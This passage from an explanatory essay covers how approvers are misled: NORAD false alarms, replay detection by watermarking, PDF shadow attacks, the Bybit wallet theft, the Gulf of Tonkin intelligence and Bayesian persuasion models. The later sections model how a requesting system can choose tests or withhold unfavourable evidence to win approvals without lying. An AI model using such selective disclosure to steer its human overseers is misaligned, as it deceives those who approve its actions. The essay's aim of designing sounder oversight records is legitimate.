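The documents give six minutes in some places and eight in others, probably because they measure different steps. What exposed the false attack was mainly the sensors. The satellites that watch for missile launches were working normally and had seen none. The radars were also working normally and had detected no missiles from submarines, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 of them on the way. (A later posting by the National Security Archive puts the total on the screens at 1,400 missiles.)

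Ten fighters took off in response, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of the nuclear forces. The officers saw no need for the next and final stage of consultation, a conference that would have included the president.

According to a much-repeated story, Brzezinski was woken at three in the morning and told of 250 missiles, then of 2,200. He was about to telephone Carter when he heard that the other warning systems showed nothing. The story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who was on the White House staff at the time. In 2012 the National Security Archive accepted that this happened during the false alarm of 9 November 1979, but the date is doubtful. The hour fits better with another false alarm, which began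 at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980.

Brown was reassured by what had happened. He wrote in his memo that the Pentagon had eliminated the possibility of a repeat by forbidding anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without advance warning. Within four months, test data had twice more entered the warning system as real, by other routes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how a computer at a new radar site treated a simulated missile as real on 5 March, and how an operator in Australia, following a mistaken instruction, put a switch in the wrong position on 6 March. Staff recognised both errors immediately, in the second case partly because the organisers had told everyone involved about the test 72 hours ahead.

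### Why two kinds of sensor are better than two sensors

After further alarms in June 1980, two senators investigated the warning system. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), explains dual phenomenology, the principle that had protected the system. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, while radars detect a solid object in flight. A reflection or a hot patch of ground may look like a rocket motor in satellite data, but it will not show up on radar as an object heading for North America.

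The senators call this a design feature, though people often describe it as a rule that nobody may respond until both kinds of sensor report an attack. In practice, officers required both reports only for the gravest steps. Fighters and command aircraft took off on a report from a single source.

A calculation with invented figures illustrates the value of independence. Suppose each kind of sensor falsely shows an attack during one hour in 10,000, or a little less than once a year. If the errors are unrelated, both will do so in the same hour only once in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. Now suppose both sets of data pass through one computer that shows a false attack during one hour in 10,000. The two displays will then agree on a false attack about once a year, so the second sensor adds almost no protection.

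How the sensors were connected therefore mattered as much as the sensors themselves. The satellites and the newest submarine-watching radars sent their data straight to all four main command posts, and NORAD also sent its own analysis to the other three. An officer at Strategic Air Command could compare the data with NORAD's analysis. Natanz had plenty of pressure sensors, but they were all of one type and all reported to controllers that the attackers had infected, so together they amounted to only one independent source.

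On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines and, eighteen seconds later, more. Its officers telephoned NORAD to check, and the staff there had no sign of any missiles. The false alarm came from a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled NORAD's messages. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the error because they had no screen showing what NORAD was transmitting.

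Crews ran to their bombers and started the engines, as their instructions required after any indication of an attack. Within minutes the command posts concluded that the data was wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the pattern of launches made no sense, and the posts were receiving different numbers. The last two signs can expose a random fault, but someone forging an attack would make the pattern sensible and send every post the same numbers, so only the sensors could reveal the forgery. Afterwards NORAD installed a screen for its outgoing messages, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft.

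The comparison takes time, which is scarce in a missile attack. Satellites should detect a launch almost immediately, but the northern radars would detect missiles launched from the Soviet Union only several minutes later, and the whole flight would last about half an hour. Missiles from submarines would arrive sooner and could destroy many of the radars and command posts. Each kind of sensor also produces false alarms. In October 1979 a radar reported a launch after detecting an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and over that whole year officers held 78 conferences about detections that might have been threats to North America.

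Whether to require sensors to agree before acting also depends on which mistake is worse. Someone about to launch nuclear weapons should require every kind of sensor to report an attack, since acting on a false report would be a catastrophe. An operator at Natanz should have stopped the cascade if any independent sensor showed trouble, even while the others looked normal. Independent readings are useful in both cases, but requiring all of them to show trouble before a shutdown at Natanz would have made the Stuxnet attack easier.

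Brown argued that people had shown good judgement and would do so again. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, according to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment, or if relations had been in crisis, officers might have been more willing to believe the screens and might have sent up bombers. Satellites would also have detected a real Soviet test, making it harder to see that the attack on the screens was false.

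False data can also lead one side to take real actions that the other side then detects. The American fighters did take off, and Soviet radar operators who saw them would have been right to report it. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether such an alert could set off a chain reaction, and an official would not rule it out. He said he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's. According to the State Department's published records, the Soviet ambassador delivered a message from Leonid Brezhnev to Carter about the alarm on 14 November. Brezhnev wrote that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

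### Testing whether a reading is live

A plant with only one kind of sensor can still test whether its readings are current. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a method in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009), the year before researchers discovered Stuxnet. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands, for instance by opening a valve slightly more or less than necessary. Engineers call this physical watermarking. Live readings will show the effects of the latest signal, which a recording made earlier can't contain.

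Many control systems already compare each reading with a prediction. If *y*ᵢ is a reading, *ŷ*ᵢ is the value that a model of the plant predicts from the commands, and σ² is the usual variance of the difference, the system adds up the last *T* squared errors:

*g* = Σ (*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ)² / σ²

The detector raises an alarm if *g* passes a threshold. (With several sensors, a matrix replaces σ².) On its own, this test often misses a replay, because old readings from a steadily running plant fit the prediction about as well as new ones. Mo and Sinopoli showed that for a large class of systems, the alarm eventually sounds no more often during a replay than in normal operation.

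The nudges change this. Suppose a pressure gauge should read 100, with random errors whose standard deviation is 1. Every second the controller adds a nudge that also has a standard deviation of 1 and affects only the next reading. If the latest nudge is +1, the model predicts 101, and a live gauge will read about 101. A recording made when the nudge was −1 will read about 99, which is 2 below the prediction.

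Over many readings, the squared error averages 1 for live data. For a recording it averages 3, with 1 each from the gauge's ordinary errors, the old nudges in the recording and the new nudges missing from it. With *T* = 30, *g* therefore averages 30 for live data and 90 for a recording. A threshold of 50.9 gives a false alarm in 1% of checks on live data and flags about 97% of checks on a recording, compared with only 1% without the nudges.

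One check every 30 seconds at that threshold would still produce about 29 false alarms a day, and operators would soon ignore them. Raising the threshold to 75 reduces that number to about one a month. Each check then catches a recording only about 72% of the time, but the ten checks made during a five-minute replay would almost certainly catch it.

The nudges also make the plant run slightly worse. Halving their size would do less harm, but each check would catch only about 28% of recordings at the threshold of 50.9. Choosing the size would have been difficult at Natanz, where even a slight rise in pressure made enrichment less efficient.

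An attacker who learns the secret signal can defeat the test. If he can read each nudge as the controller sends it, and has a reasonable model of the plant, he can calculate the proper response and add it to the recording. The pressure attack had this access because its code handled every signal between the controller's program and the equipment. The speed attack suspended the program, which would also have stopped any test running inside it. To work against Stuxnet, the nudges and the test would have had to come from a separate, uninfected device with its own connection to the valves and sensors.

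Watermarking is also weaker against an attacker who alters the live readings instead of replaying a recording. The altered readings still show the response to the nudges, and the attacker can add an error that grows too slowly for the test to detect. The method also works only on a process that the defender can influence. A controller can move a valve and check whether the pressure changes, but NORAD had no way to influence a Soviet missile to check whether it was real.

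## How can people sign something other than what they were shown?

A display mismatch misleads an approver about the action they are signing, whereas Stuxnet misled the operators at Natanz about the condition of their machines. Cryptographers were already working on display mismatches in the late 1990s. Two of them, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen, coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998, according to *What is WYSIWYS?*, an explainer from Cryptomathic, which Landrock founded.

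A year later Stabell-Kulø, Arild and Myrvang described the problem for smart cards. A smart card can guard a private key and compute signatures, but it has no screen, so it signs whatever the attached computer sends it. Their solution added an online server and secret code tables, so a false signature required the server and the computer to collude. They conceded that the solution was slightly awkward to use.

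Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the phrase itself "intrinsically wrong", because a signature covers bytes and nobody looks at bytes. A text file stores the character 5 as the number 53, for instance, and a font determines which shape appears on the screen for 53. They therefore set two conditions. First, the display software and the signing device must receive the same bytes. Second, the signer and any later reader must see the same meaning in them. If *F*ₛ stands for everything the signer's computer does to turn a document into an image, and *F*ᵥ for what the reader's computer does, then

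*F*ₛ(doc) ≡ *F*ᵥ(doc)

where ≡ means "has the same meaning as". The two images need not look identical, since a faxed order is still an order if it arrives blurred but legible. But the condition has to hold on any computer, with any software, at any time after the signature.

### Signed documents that change their appearance

The second condition fails if a document can change its own appearance. Alsaid and Mitchell's *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures* discusses Word and Excel files in which the author embeds a small program that changes the displayed text when someone later opens the file. The file's bytes stay the same, so the signature remains valid.

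PDF viewers warn users about tricks of this kind, but Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann (2021) found in *Shadow Attacks* that attackers could get the same result without an embedded program. A PDF file consists of numbered objects, such as pages, images and fonts, and an index of their locations. Software can edit the file by leaving the old part unchanged and adding new objects and a new index at the end. This lets a second person sign a contract without invalidating the first signature, which covers only the bytes that existed when it was made. It also means that each PDF viewer has to determine whether the added material is harmless.

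An attacker who helps to draft a PDF contract can prepare the file before anyone signs so that its appearance can be changed afterwards. In one attack, a picture with the words "Sign me to get the reward!" covers the sentence "You are fired!". After the signature, the attacker adds an entry that reclassifies the picture as metadata. Vulnerable PDF viewers treat this change as harmless and stop displaying the picture, which reveals the sentence. In another attack, the attacker adds a font that swaps the shapes of the digits. The signer sees the account number US90 5628 3174 5628 3174 and a later reader sees US01 2345 6789 2345 6789, although the stored text has not changed. Mainka and colleagues tested 29 PDF viewers and found that 16, including Adobe Acrobat and Foxit Reader, were vulnerable to at least one attack.

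The signers in these attacks saw a harmless document and meant to sign it. The victim is the later reader, who takes a valid signature as proof that the signers approved something else.

One remedy is to sign a fixed image of each page, which contains no fonts or programs. Alsaid and Mitchell note that the image takes up more space and that nobody can edit it. Malicious code could still swap the document after the signer views it and before the device signs. No file format prevents this, because the swap breaks the first condition, that the screen and the signing device receive the same bytes. Josang and Alfayyadh, in *Robust WYSIWYS*, add that a compromised computer can wrongly impose liability on a signer or remove it, since a signer who regrets a deal can blame the machine.

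### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, in what was then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Bybit kept much of its ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay offline. At least three people had to sign before money could leave this wallet. They coordinated through the website of another company, Safe, and signed on hardware devices that held their private keys.

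Most of what follows comes from two sources. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) examines the altered code. *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (The Block, 2025) reports the interim findings of Sygnia, a security firm that examined the signers' computers.

1. The attackers took over the computer of a Safe developer. Two days before the theft they used this access to alter a program file on Safe's servers, which visitors' browsers loaded with the website.
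2. Bybit's staff opened the website to move ether from the cold wallet to one for everyday use. The altered code checked whose wallet it was. For other customers it did nothing, so they had no reason to complain.
3. The web page showed the first signer the routine transfer. When the signer went ahead, the code saved a copy of the transfer and sent a different instruction to the hardware device.
4. The signer approved on the device, which produced a genuine signature on the substituted instruction. The code attached this signature to the saved copy, so that Safe's server, and probably the next signer's screen, still showed the routine transfer.
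5. The code did the same to the other signers, until there were three signatures.
6. The attackers submitted the substituted instruction and the signatures to the Ethereum network themselves. The network checked the signatures, found them valid and carried out the instruction.
7. Two minutes later the attackers put clean files back on Safe's servers. Copies of the altered file survived in the signers' browsers, where Sygnia found them.

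The table compares the instruction that the devices signed with an ordinary transfer of ether.

| Field | Ordinary transfer | What the devices signed |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Another Bybit wallet | A program written by the attackers |
| Amount | The sum to be moved | 0 |
| Data | None | A long string of letters and digits beginning a9059cbb |
| Operation | 0 (call) | 1 (delegatecall) |

The last row gave the attackers control of the wallet. A wallet of this kind is a program on the Ethereum network, and the first slot of its storage holds the address of the code it runs. An ordinary call from the wallet runs another program's code on that program's data, while a delegatecall runs it on the wallet's own data. The attackers had written a function that copied an address it was given into the first slot. When the wallet ran this function through a delegatecall, the address of the attackers'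 code replaced the original one, so they could empty the wallet without any more signatures.

*RiskTagger* (2025), a paper on tracing laundered cryptocurrency, reports a loss of about $1.5 billion, although the values it lists for each asset total slightly under $1.4 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for the North Korean government. Sygnia found no sign that anyone had broken into Bybit's own systems.

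### Why three signers were no better than one

Requiring several signatures protects well against a stolen key if separate parties control the keys. In March 2022, attackers robbed the Ronin Bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between networks, even though it required five of nine signatures. *Lessons Not Learned* (2026), a review of such thefts, explains that one company held four of the keys and could use a fifth through an old permission that nobody had revoked.

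Bybit's keys were never stolen. Its signers all relied on the same website, and Sygnia found the altered code on every computer they used to sign. Signers beyond the first three would have loaded the same file and seen the same transfer. Adding them could even have made matters worse, because people may feel safer signing when colleagues already have. Commander Carlson of USS Sides reasoned similarly when he decided that Captain Rogers must know something he did not.

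To prevent this, Syed, Khan and Akrama's *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) requires every group of signers able to approve a transaction to include at least one who checks it independently. If any *m* out of *n* signers can approve, at least *n* − *m* + 1 must check independently, since otherwise *m* signers who don't check could approve by themselves. A wallet that needs three signatures therefore requires one independent checker if it has three signers, three if it has five, and eight if it has ten. Adding signers without raising the threshold makes the requirement harder to meet.

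In the year before the Bybit theft, WazirX lost $230 million and Radiant Capital lost $50 million in similar thefts, according to *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, an analysis by the security company Trail of Bits. Auditors had examined the code of Bybit's wallet but not the interface people used to approve transactions, according to *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026). For each year from 2023 to 2025, that study attributes between 66% and 75% of cryptocurrency losses to attacks on people and procedures, a category that also includes stolen keys.

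### Tying the code to the payment

European payment rules address display mismatches through a requirement called dynamic linking. As Syed and colleagues summarise it, the code that authorises a payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and must become invalid if either changes. Suppose a customer orders a €50 payment to a plumber, and malware on her computer changes it to €5,000 for a thief. The code she generated for the plumber's payment will not match the order that reaches the bank, so the bank will refuse to pay.

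The malware can instead try to make the customer generate a code for the thief's payment. Her only protection then is to notice that the amount or payee is wrong, which requires her to see and understand the true details. *Designed to Fail* (Blom, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2012) describes how this check failed with handheld card readers. The customer copied an eight-digit number from the bank's web page into the reader, which produced a code. For riskier payments, some banks also made customers type in the last eight digits of the payee's account, so that the code depended on them. But malware in the browser could display the last eight digits of the thief's account and label them a random security number. The customer would type them in, and the reader would produce a code correctly linked to the thief's account.

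Dynamic linking also assumes that the action is a payment. Bybit's signers approved a transaction with an amount of zero and a destination they would not have recognised. A code linked to those two fields would have matched the instruction but not covered the operation that handed over control of the wallet.

### Screens that the computer cannot alter

A trusted display is a screen whose content comes from a component that the party requesting approval cannot alter. Blom and colleagues require that whatever appears on the screen be part of what the card signs, and that the card sign only after the user consents.

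Researchers tested a USB-connected card reader that the Dutch bank ABN-AMRO gave its customers. Its manufacturer called it "the most secure sign-what-you-see end-user device ever seen". The reader had its own screen and buttons because its designers distrusted the computer, but the computer still controlled when it signed. The reader displayed the payment, waited for the customer to press OK and reported this to the computer, which then sent the command to produce the signature. Malware on the computer could send that command without waiting for the customer, so the bank could receive a valid authorisation for a payment that nobody had approved.

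Even when the reader worked as intended, its screen showed only the number of transfers and their total, for example one transfer of €123. If a thief had changed the payee but not the amount, the screen would have shown the same message.

The attackers had not tampered with the hardware devices that Bybit's signers used, but the devices' screens were limited in what they could show. Rivas and colleagues did not know which display the signers had, so they reconstructed the possible ones. Some devices show the fields of the instruction, much as in the right-hand column of the table. Others show only a hash, which forces the user to "blind sign". Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which helped investigate the theft, told Communications of the ACM in *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that the signers approved without checking the full details on the device.

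Checking might not have saved them. A careful signer with the better kind of screen could have noticed that the operation was 1, when a transfer of ether has 0, but Bybit had used the same operation for a legitimate transfer of tokens on 14 January. Decoding the long string of data would have shown a call to a function named "transfer", because the attackers had given their function the name and format of an ordinary token payment. To recognise the danger, the signer would have needed to know that a delegatecall to an unfamiliar program can replace the wallet's own code.

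Most people do not read signing requests closely. Qin and Duan surveyed 50 wallet users, most of them experienced, for *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026). While 78% said they checked the amount and 71% the recipient, 64% relied mainly on a familiar interface or brand to decide whether a request was safe. The researchers then showed 30 people simulated requests: 43% agreed to sign an ordinary spending request, 43% a request from a suspicious contract, and 40% a phishing request.

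Qin and Duan also built a tool that translates requests into plain language, such as "You are allowing Contract X to spend up to 100 USDC on your behalf", and colour-codes them by risk. In an experiment with 128 people, those using the tool identified risky requests more accurately than those using a standard wallet screen. The experiment used no real money, and most participants were ordinary users rather than professionals guarding an exchange's reserves.

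A translation also gives attackers something new to corrupt. If the tool runs in the same browser as a compromised website, they may be able to change the explanation along with the rest of the page. The signer then has to trust whoever wrote the explanation, as people already do when an AI agent writes the prompt asking them to approve its command.

### Recomputing the transaction on a second machine

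A signer can avoid trusting the website by computing the hash of the intended transaction on a separate computer and comparing it with the hash on the hardware device. Trail of Bits recommends doing this with a script that anyone can download. It would probably have worked at Bybit, because the script's hash of the routine transfer would not have matched the device's hash of the substituted instruction.

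An Ethereum hash has 64 characters, each with 16 possible values. Comparing them all is tedious, so a busy person may check only the first four and last four. An attacker can vary an unimportant field of the malicious instruction until those eight characters match, which takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average, or a little over an hour at a million attempts per second. Matching all 64 is not feasible, which is why Trail of Bits tells signers to compare the whole hash.

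The second computer also needs to start from the right transaction. If the signer copies the details from a compromised website that supplies the substituted instruction, both machines will compute the same hash, and the match will falsely reassure the signer. The signer must either enter the transfer from an independent source, such as a written order from the finance department, or read and understand the copied fields, which again means interpreting a delegatecall and a string beginning a9059cbb.

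### Giving signers less to read

Rivas and colleagues suggest that Bybit should have used a simpler wallet. Bybit needed to send ether and tokens to a few destinations, and a wallet that could do only this would have had no delegatecall for attackers to exploit. Its requests would also have been short enough to display in plain words. Trail of Bits similarly recommends disabling delegatecall, restricting where money can go and delaying large movements so that staff have time to react. These measures limit the harm when someone approves a request without reading it. They are less convenient for an exchange that needs its wallet to do new things, and somebody still has to approve changes to the restrictions.

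After the theft, Safe changed its server to reject any proposal whose signature does not match the accompanying transaction. This would have stopped the thieves' code, which attached signatures on one instruction to a copy of another. But attackers who control the web page could get around this check by sending the substituted instruction to the server and changing only what the page displays.

Syed and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which the customer's confirmed instruction goes directly to the signing machines, bypassing the system that builds the transaction. The machines decode the exact bytes they are about to sign, check that the transaction's effects match the instruction, and hold any transaction they cannot interpret. Changes to the wallet's own code need a separate approval. In a simulation, a simplified version rejected all 1,200 bad requests and accepted all 3,000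 valid ones. When the researchers corrupted the source of the instructions, malicious requests got through, though a spending cap limited the losses. The tests used made-up records and no real transaction decoder, which would be one of the hardest parts to get right.

A theft from the exchange Binance in October 2026 prompted the paper. Binance preliminarily estimated the loss at $6.3 billion and had found no evidence that anyone stole its wallets' private keys. An early update suggested that the attackers may have come in through an engineer's laptop and reached an internal service. If so, this was not a display mismatch. The attackers would not have needed to show anyone a false screen, since an exchange that pays out automatically can have its keys sign a theft without any person approving it.

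The proposal does not cover customers who knowingly approve an attacker's address themselves, as Mrs Philipp did with the fraudster's accounts.

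## How can accurate information lead to the wrong approval?

Bybit's signers and the operators at Natanz relied on false screens, but someone can also mislead an approver with true statements. They can leave out facts that would change the decision (selection) or word the facts so that one answer looks better (framing). Selection contributed to the American air strikes on North Vietnam in August 1964, as did a bad translation.

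### The attack that did not happen

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer USS Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. That attack is not in doubt, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008). On the night of 4 August, Maddox and another destroyer, USS Turner Joy, reported a second attack and fired at radar contacts for about two hours. President Lyndon Johnson ordered retaliatory air strikes. On 7 August, Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which let him use armed force in Southeast Asia and became the legal basis for a much larger war.

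The second attack never took place. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a classified 2001 history, Robert Hanyok reconstructed the events from 122 signals intelligence reports. His employer, the National Security Agency (NSA), had used only 15 published reports to support the official version. Hanyok found that North Vietnam's navy spent the night salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August. The NSA did not release his study until 2005. According to a New York Times reporter quoted by the National Security Archive, senior officials feared comparisons with the flawed intelligence on Iraq.

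The table gives the main reports and orders in Greenwich Mean Time.

| Time, 4–5 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:15 to 11:40 | Phu Bai, a listening post in South Vietnam, warns of an operation against the destroyers and names three boats |
| 14:40 | Phu Bai reports that one of those boats and another torpedo boat are about to be towed away. At almost the same moment the destroyers open fire |
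| 18:38 | San Miguel, a listening post in the Philippines, reports the message behind the warning as an order about refuelling |
| 19:33 | NSA issues a translation that seems to describe the battle: "we sacrificed two ships and all the rest are okay" |
| 00:00 | The order to carry out the air strikes reaches the Pacific command |
| 01:30 | NSA's first summary concedes that the boats in the warning were probably not involved, and suggests that others were |
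| 03:30 | The strike aircraft take off |

Phu Bai's warning was an interpretation of an intercepted message. The message named no target, and its key phrase could also mean a voyage. The report about towing removed most of the basis for the warning, but NSA did not tell the warning's recipients. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two ships, believed the warning described an actual North Vietnamese plan.

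Soon after the shooting stopped, Captain Herrick reported "many doubts" about the attack. The sonar operators had mistaken the noise of their own ships' propellers, reflected off the rudders, for torpedoes. Johnson had already approved a strike, but Hanyok's *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006) describes how the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, waited for confirmation before letting it go ahead. The confirmation came from NSA's translation. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the Pacific commander, told the Pentagon that the translation "pins it down better than anything so far".

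McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff then listed five reasons for believing in the attack. Two came from the translation, and a third was Admiral Sharp's own judgement, which the translation had settled. The other two were sightings of a searchlight and of lights on a boat. As with the pressure sensors at Natanz, there were fewer independent reasons than there seemed to be.

The translation was inaccurate. Hanyok shows that NSA had joined two separate messages and written "two ships" where San Miguel had translated "two comrades". The comrades were probably casualties from 2 August. The first message was ready for transmission about an hour after the destroyers opened fire, so someone must have drafted it near the start of the supposed battle. NSA's version did not highlight that time.

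### Six reports out of fifty-nine

NSA became more selective after the strikes. Hanyok counted 59 intelligence reports relevant to 4 August. A chronology that NSA completed in October used only six of them, all suggesting hostile intent. Johnson and Congress had acted two months earlier, so these figures do not show what information Johnson lacked on 4 August. But NSA later relied on the chronology to answer Congress, and in 1968 a Senate committee investigated the incident using the same six reports.

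The search for further evidence was also selective. On 6 August NSA asked the listening team aboard the Maddox for anything that "provides proof" of an attack. The team had nothing to send. A request for any evidence for or against an attack might have produced a more useful answer.

Congress had also acted on incomplete information in August. McNamara assured the Senate that the destroyers had no connection with South Vietnamese raids on the coast. Hanyok agrees that different officers ran the two programmes and did not plan them together. But the administration never mentioned that raiders were heading up the North Vietnamese coast on the night of 4 August, which could have explained any hostile activity there.

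### Did anyone mean to mislead?

An early press account, reproduced in History News Network's *Robert J. Hanyok*, reported that NSA officers had distorted intelligence to cover up their mistakes. Hanyok's own text is more cautious about motive. He found no document setting out a plan, and he rejected the idea that staff had yielded to White House pressure. He thought they believed the attack had happened and explained away whatever contradicted it, but he still called the later summaries "deliberately skewed".

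NSA's director of policy, Louis Giles, responded in NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that no attack had occurred but denied that anyone had withheld intelligence. He wrote that NSA had sent its reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and others, and that the October chronology was an internal history. He also pointed out that Johnson knew about the uncertainty between "comrades" and "boats".

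Hanyok replied that the directors of NSA and its military counterpart had wanted a joint study, so the chronology was not merely internal. He added that an expert had told Johnson that "comrades" could mean boats, which it cannot in Vietnamese. He thought that the irregularities, taken together, made the distortion "most likely deliberate".

Giles has a point about distribution, since much of the contrary material was probably somewhere in Washington. But sending out dozens of reports is different from telling a president that the morning's warning no longer holds. Hanyok has strong evidence that selection occurred, but circumstantial evidence that it was deliberate. An honest analyst who is sure of the answer may dismiss contrary reports as noise and leave out the same ones a dishonest analyst would.

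It is also uncertain whether fuller information would have stopped the strikes. Johnson was running for election against a more hawkish opponent, and his officials had drafted a war resolution in June. McNamara told senators in 1968 that he would have reached the same conclusion without the intercepts. But on the day, McNamara was waiting for confirmation. When two other destroyers reported a similar battle on 18 September and searchers found no wreckage, Johnson did not retaliate.

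### Persuading by choosing the test

A sender can mislead an approver by choosing what to investigate, even without hiding any result. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report everything they reveal. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By designing the investigation well, the prosecutor can get 60% of defendants convicted.

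Suppose a system submits 100 requests, of which 30 are sound. The approver cannot tell them apart and consents to any request with at least a 50% chance of being sound. Without a test, each request has a 30% chance, so the approver refuses them all. The system therefore chooses a test that passes all 30 sound requests and 30 of the 70 unsound ones. Half of the 60 requests that pass are sound, which is just enough for the approver to consent to them.

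| Test | Requests approved | Unsound requests approved | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Chosen by the system | 60 | 30 | 70 |

No report is false, because every request reported as passing did pass. The approver may also know exactly how the test works and why the system chose it. A pass really does raise the chance that a request is sound from 30% to 50%, and a fail really does lower it to zero. Given a pass, the approver has no better option than to consent. (If the exact tie seems artificial, the system can pass 29 unsound requests instead of 30, and consenting becomes slightly better than refusing.)

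The approver's beliefs are correct on average, because 60% of requests have a 50% chance of being sound and 40% have no chance, which gives 30% overall. But the test does not help the approver, who makes 70 correct decisions with or without it (last column). Only the system benefits, getting 60 approvals instead of none.

More generally, let *p* be the share of requests that are sound and *t* the probability of soundness that the approver requires. If *p* is less than *t*, the largest share of requests that any test can get approved is

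*p* / *t*

because the approved group can contain every sound request but must be at least a fraction *t* sound. A demanding approver is therefore harder to exploit. If *t* is 90%, the system gets about 33 approvals, of which about three are unsound.

An approver who dislikes harmful mistakes more will set a higher *t*. Robertson extended the courtroom example to a judge who suffers a loss from convicting an innocent person, and found persuasion less effective. For instance, if a correct decision is worth 1, a wrongful refusal 0 and a wrongful approval −2, the approver needs a 75% chance that the request is sound. The best test then obtains 40 approvals. Robertson also showed that the prosecutor needs to know precisely how much the judge dislikes such losses. A system that wrongly assumed a threshold of 50% would offer the original test and get no approvals, because a request that passes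 that test has only a 50% chance of being sound.

Real senders also lack some of the other knowledge that senders in the model have. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), for example, studies a prosecutor who doesn't know what share of defendants are guilty. Few senders could design a test that passes exactly three-sevenths of unsound requests, but anyone who wants approvals can choose a test that is a little too easy to pass. A record that stored only the word "passed" would be accurate but would miss the problem. To reveal it, the record would also need to show how often unsound requests pass and who chose the test.

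### When silence gives the sender away

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot conceal a result once it is known. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who did not make that assumption, each argued in 1981 that concealment sometimes fails to hide bad news. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* includes a model in which buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to his product.

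Suppose every request has a safety score from 1 to 5, all equally common. The system can show the true score or stay silent, but it cannot lie, and the approver knows that a score exists. If the system never showed any scores, the approver would assume the average, 3, so the system would do better to reveal every 4 and 5. The approver would then take silence to mean a score of 1, 2 or 3, averaging 2, so the system would reveal the 3s as well. With only 1s and 2s hidden, the approver would assume an average of 1.5, so the system would reveal the 2s. In the end the system hides only the 1s, and the approver can infer that any hidden score is a 1.

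This reasoning fails if the approver does not know whether the sender has any evidence. Ronald Dye developed that idea in a paper on why managers keep information from shareholders, Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. In the example, suppose only half of all requests have been scored. Out of 100 requests, 50 have no score, and the system hides the 20 that scored 1 or 2. Assuming the unscored requests are average, the 70 silent ones have a mean quality of

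(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70 ≈ 2.6

Silence makes the approver assume a score of 2.6, so the system reveals a 3 but hides a 1 or a 2. A sceptical approver marks down every silent request a little, including the honest ones, but cannot tell which ones hide a low score. If 90% of requests had scores, the approver would assume about 1.7 by the same calculation, and the system would hide only the 1s.

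People may be less sceptical than either theory assumes. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable facts and withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers who lacked repeated feedback were not suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing. Someone who approves rare, serious actions gets little such feedback.

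Officials in Washington in 1964 were in the position that Dye describes. They knew that NSA had intercepts, but they didn't know that some of them were about towing the supposed attackers. The absence of expected signals also mattered, but NSA never addressed it in its reports. On 2 August, the Americans had intercepted attack orders and reports of the destroyer's position passing between North Vietnamese stations, but they intercepted nothing comparable during the supposed battle on 4 August.

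Missing signals can be strong evidence against an attack, even though, as Giles argues, they cannot prove there was none. Suppose an official thinks an attack is 50% likely, and that the listening posts would miss all signals of it in one attack out of 20. Hearing nothing should then reduce the probability to about 5%. The official can make this calculation only if they know that someone listened and heard nothing.

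An input record that contains only what the approver saw cannot show whether the sender left anything out, so it also needs a list of the relevant material that the sender held at the time and did not show. A Senate investigator with such a list would have known that the chronology's six reports came from a set of 59, and could have asked for the other 53. The list changes Dye's situation into Milgrom's, because the sender can no longer claim that there was nothing else to show.

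Someone other than the sender should compile the list, since a sender who leaves a report out of a briefing can also leave it off the list. Ideally, a system would add each item automatically when somebody creates it. Even then, a list of existing evidence gives senders a reason not to look for bad news, because a test that nobody runs adds nothing to the list.

### The same facts in different words

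Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported the best-known experiment on framing in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another read the same outcomes described as deaths.

| Wording | Certain outcome | Gamble |
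|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | One-third chance that 600 are saved, two-thirds that nobody is: 28% |
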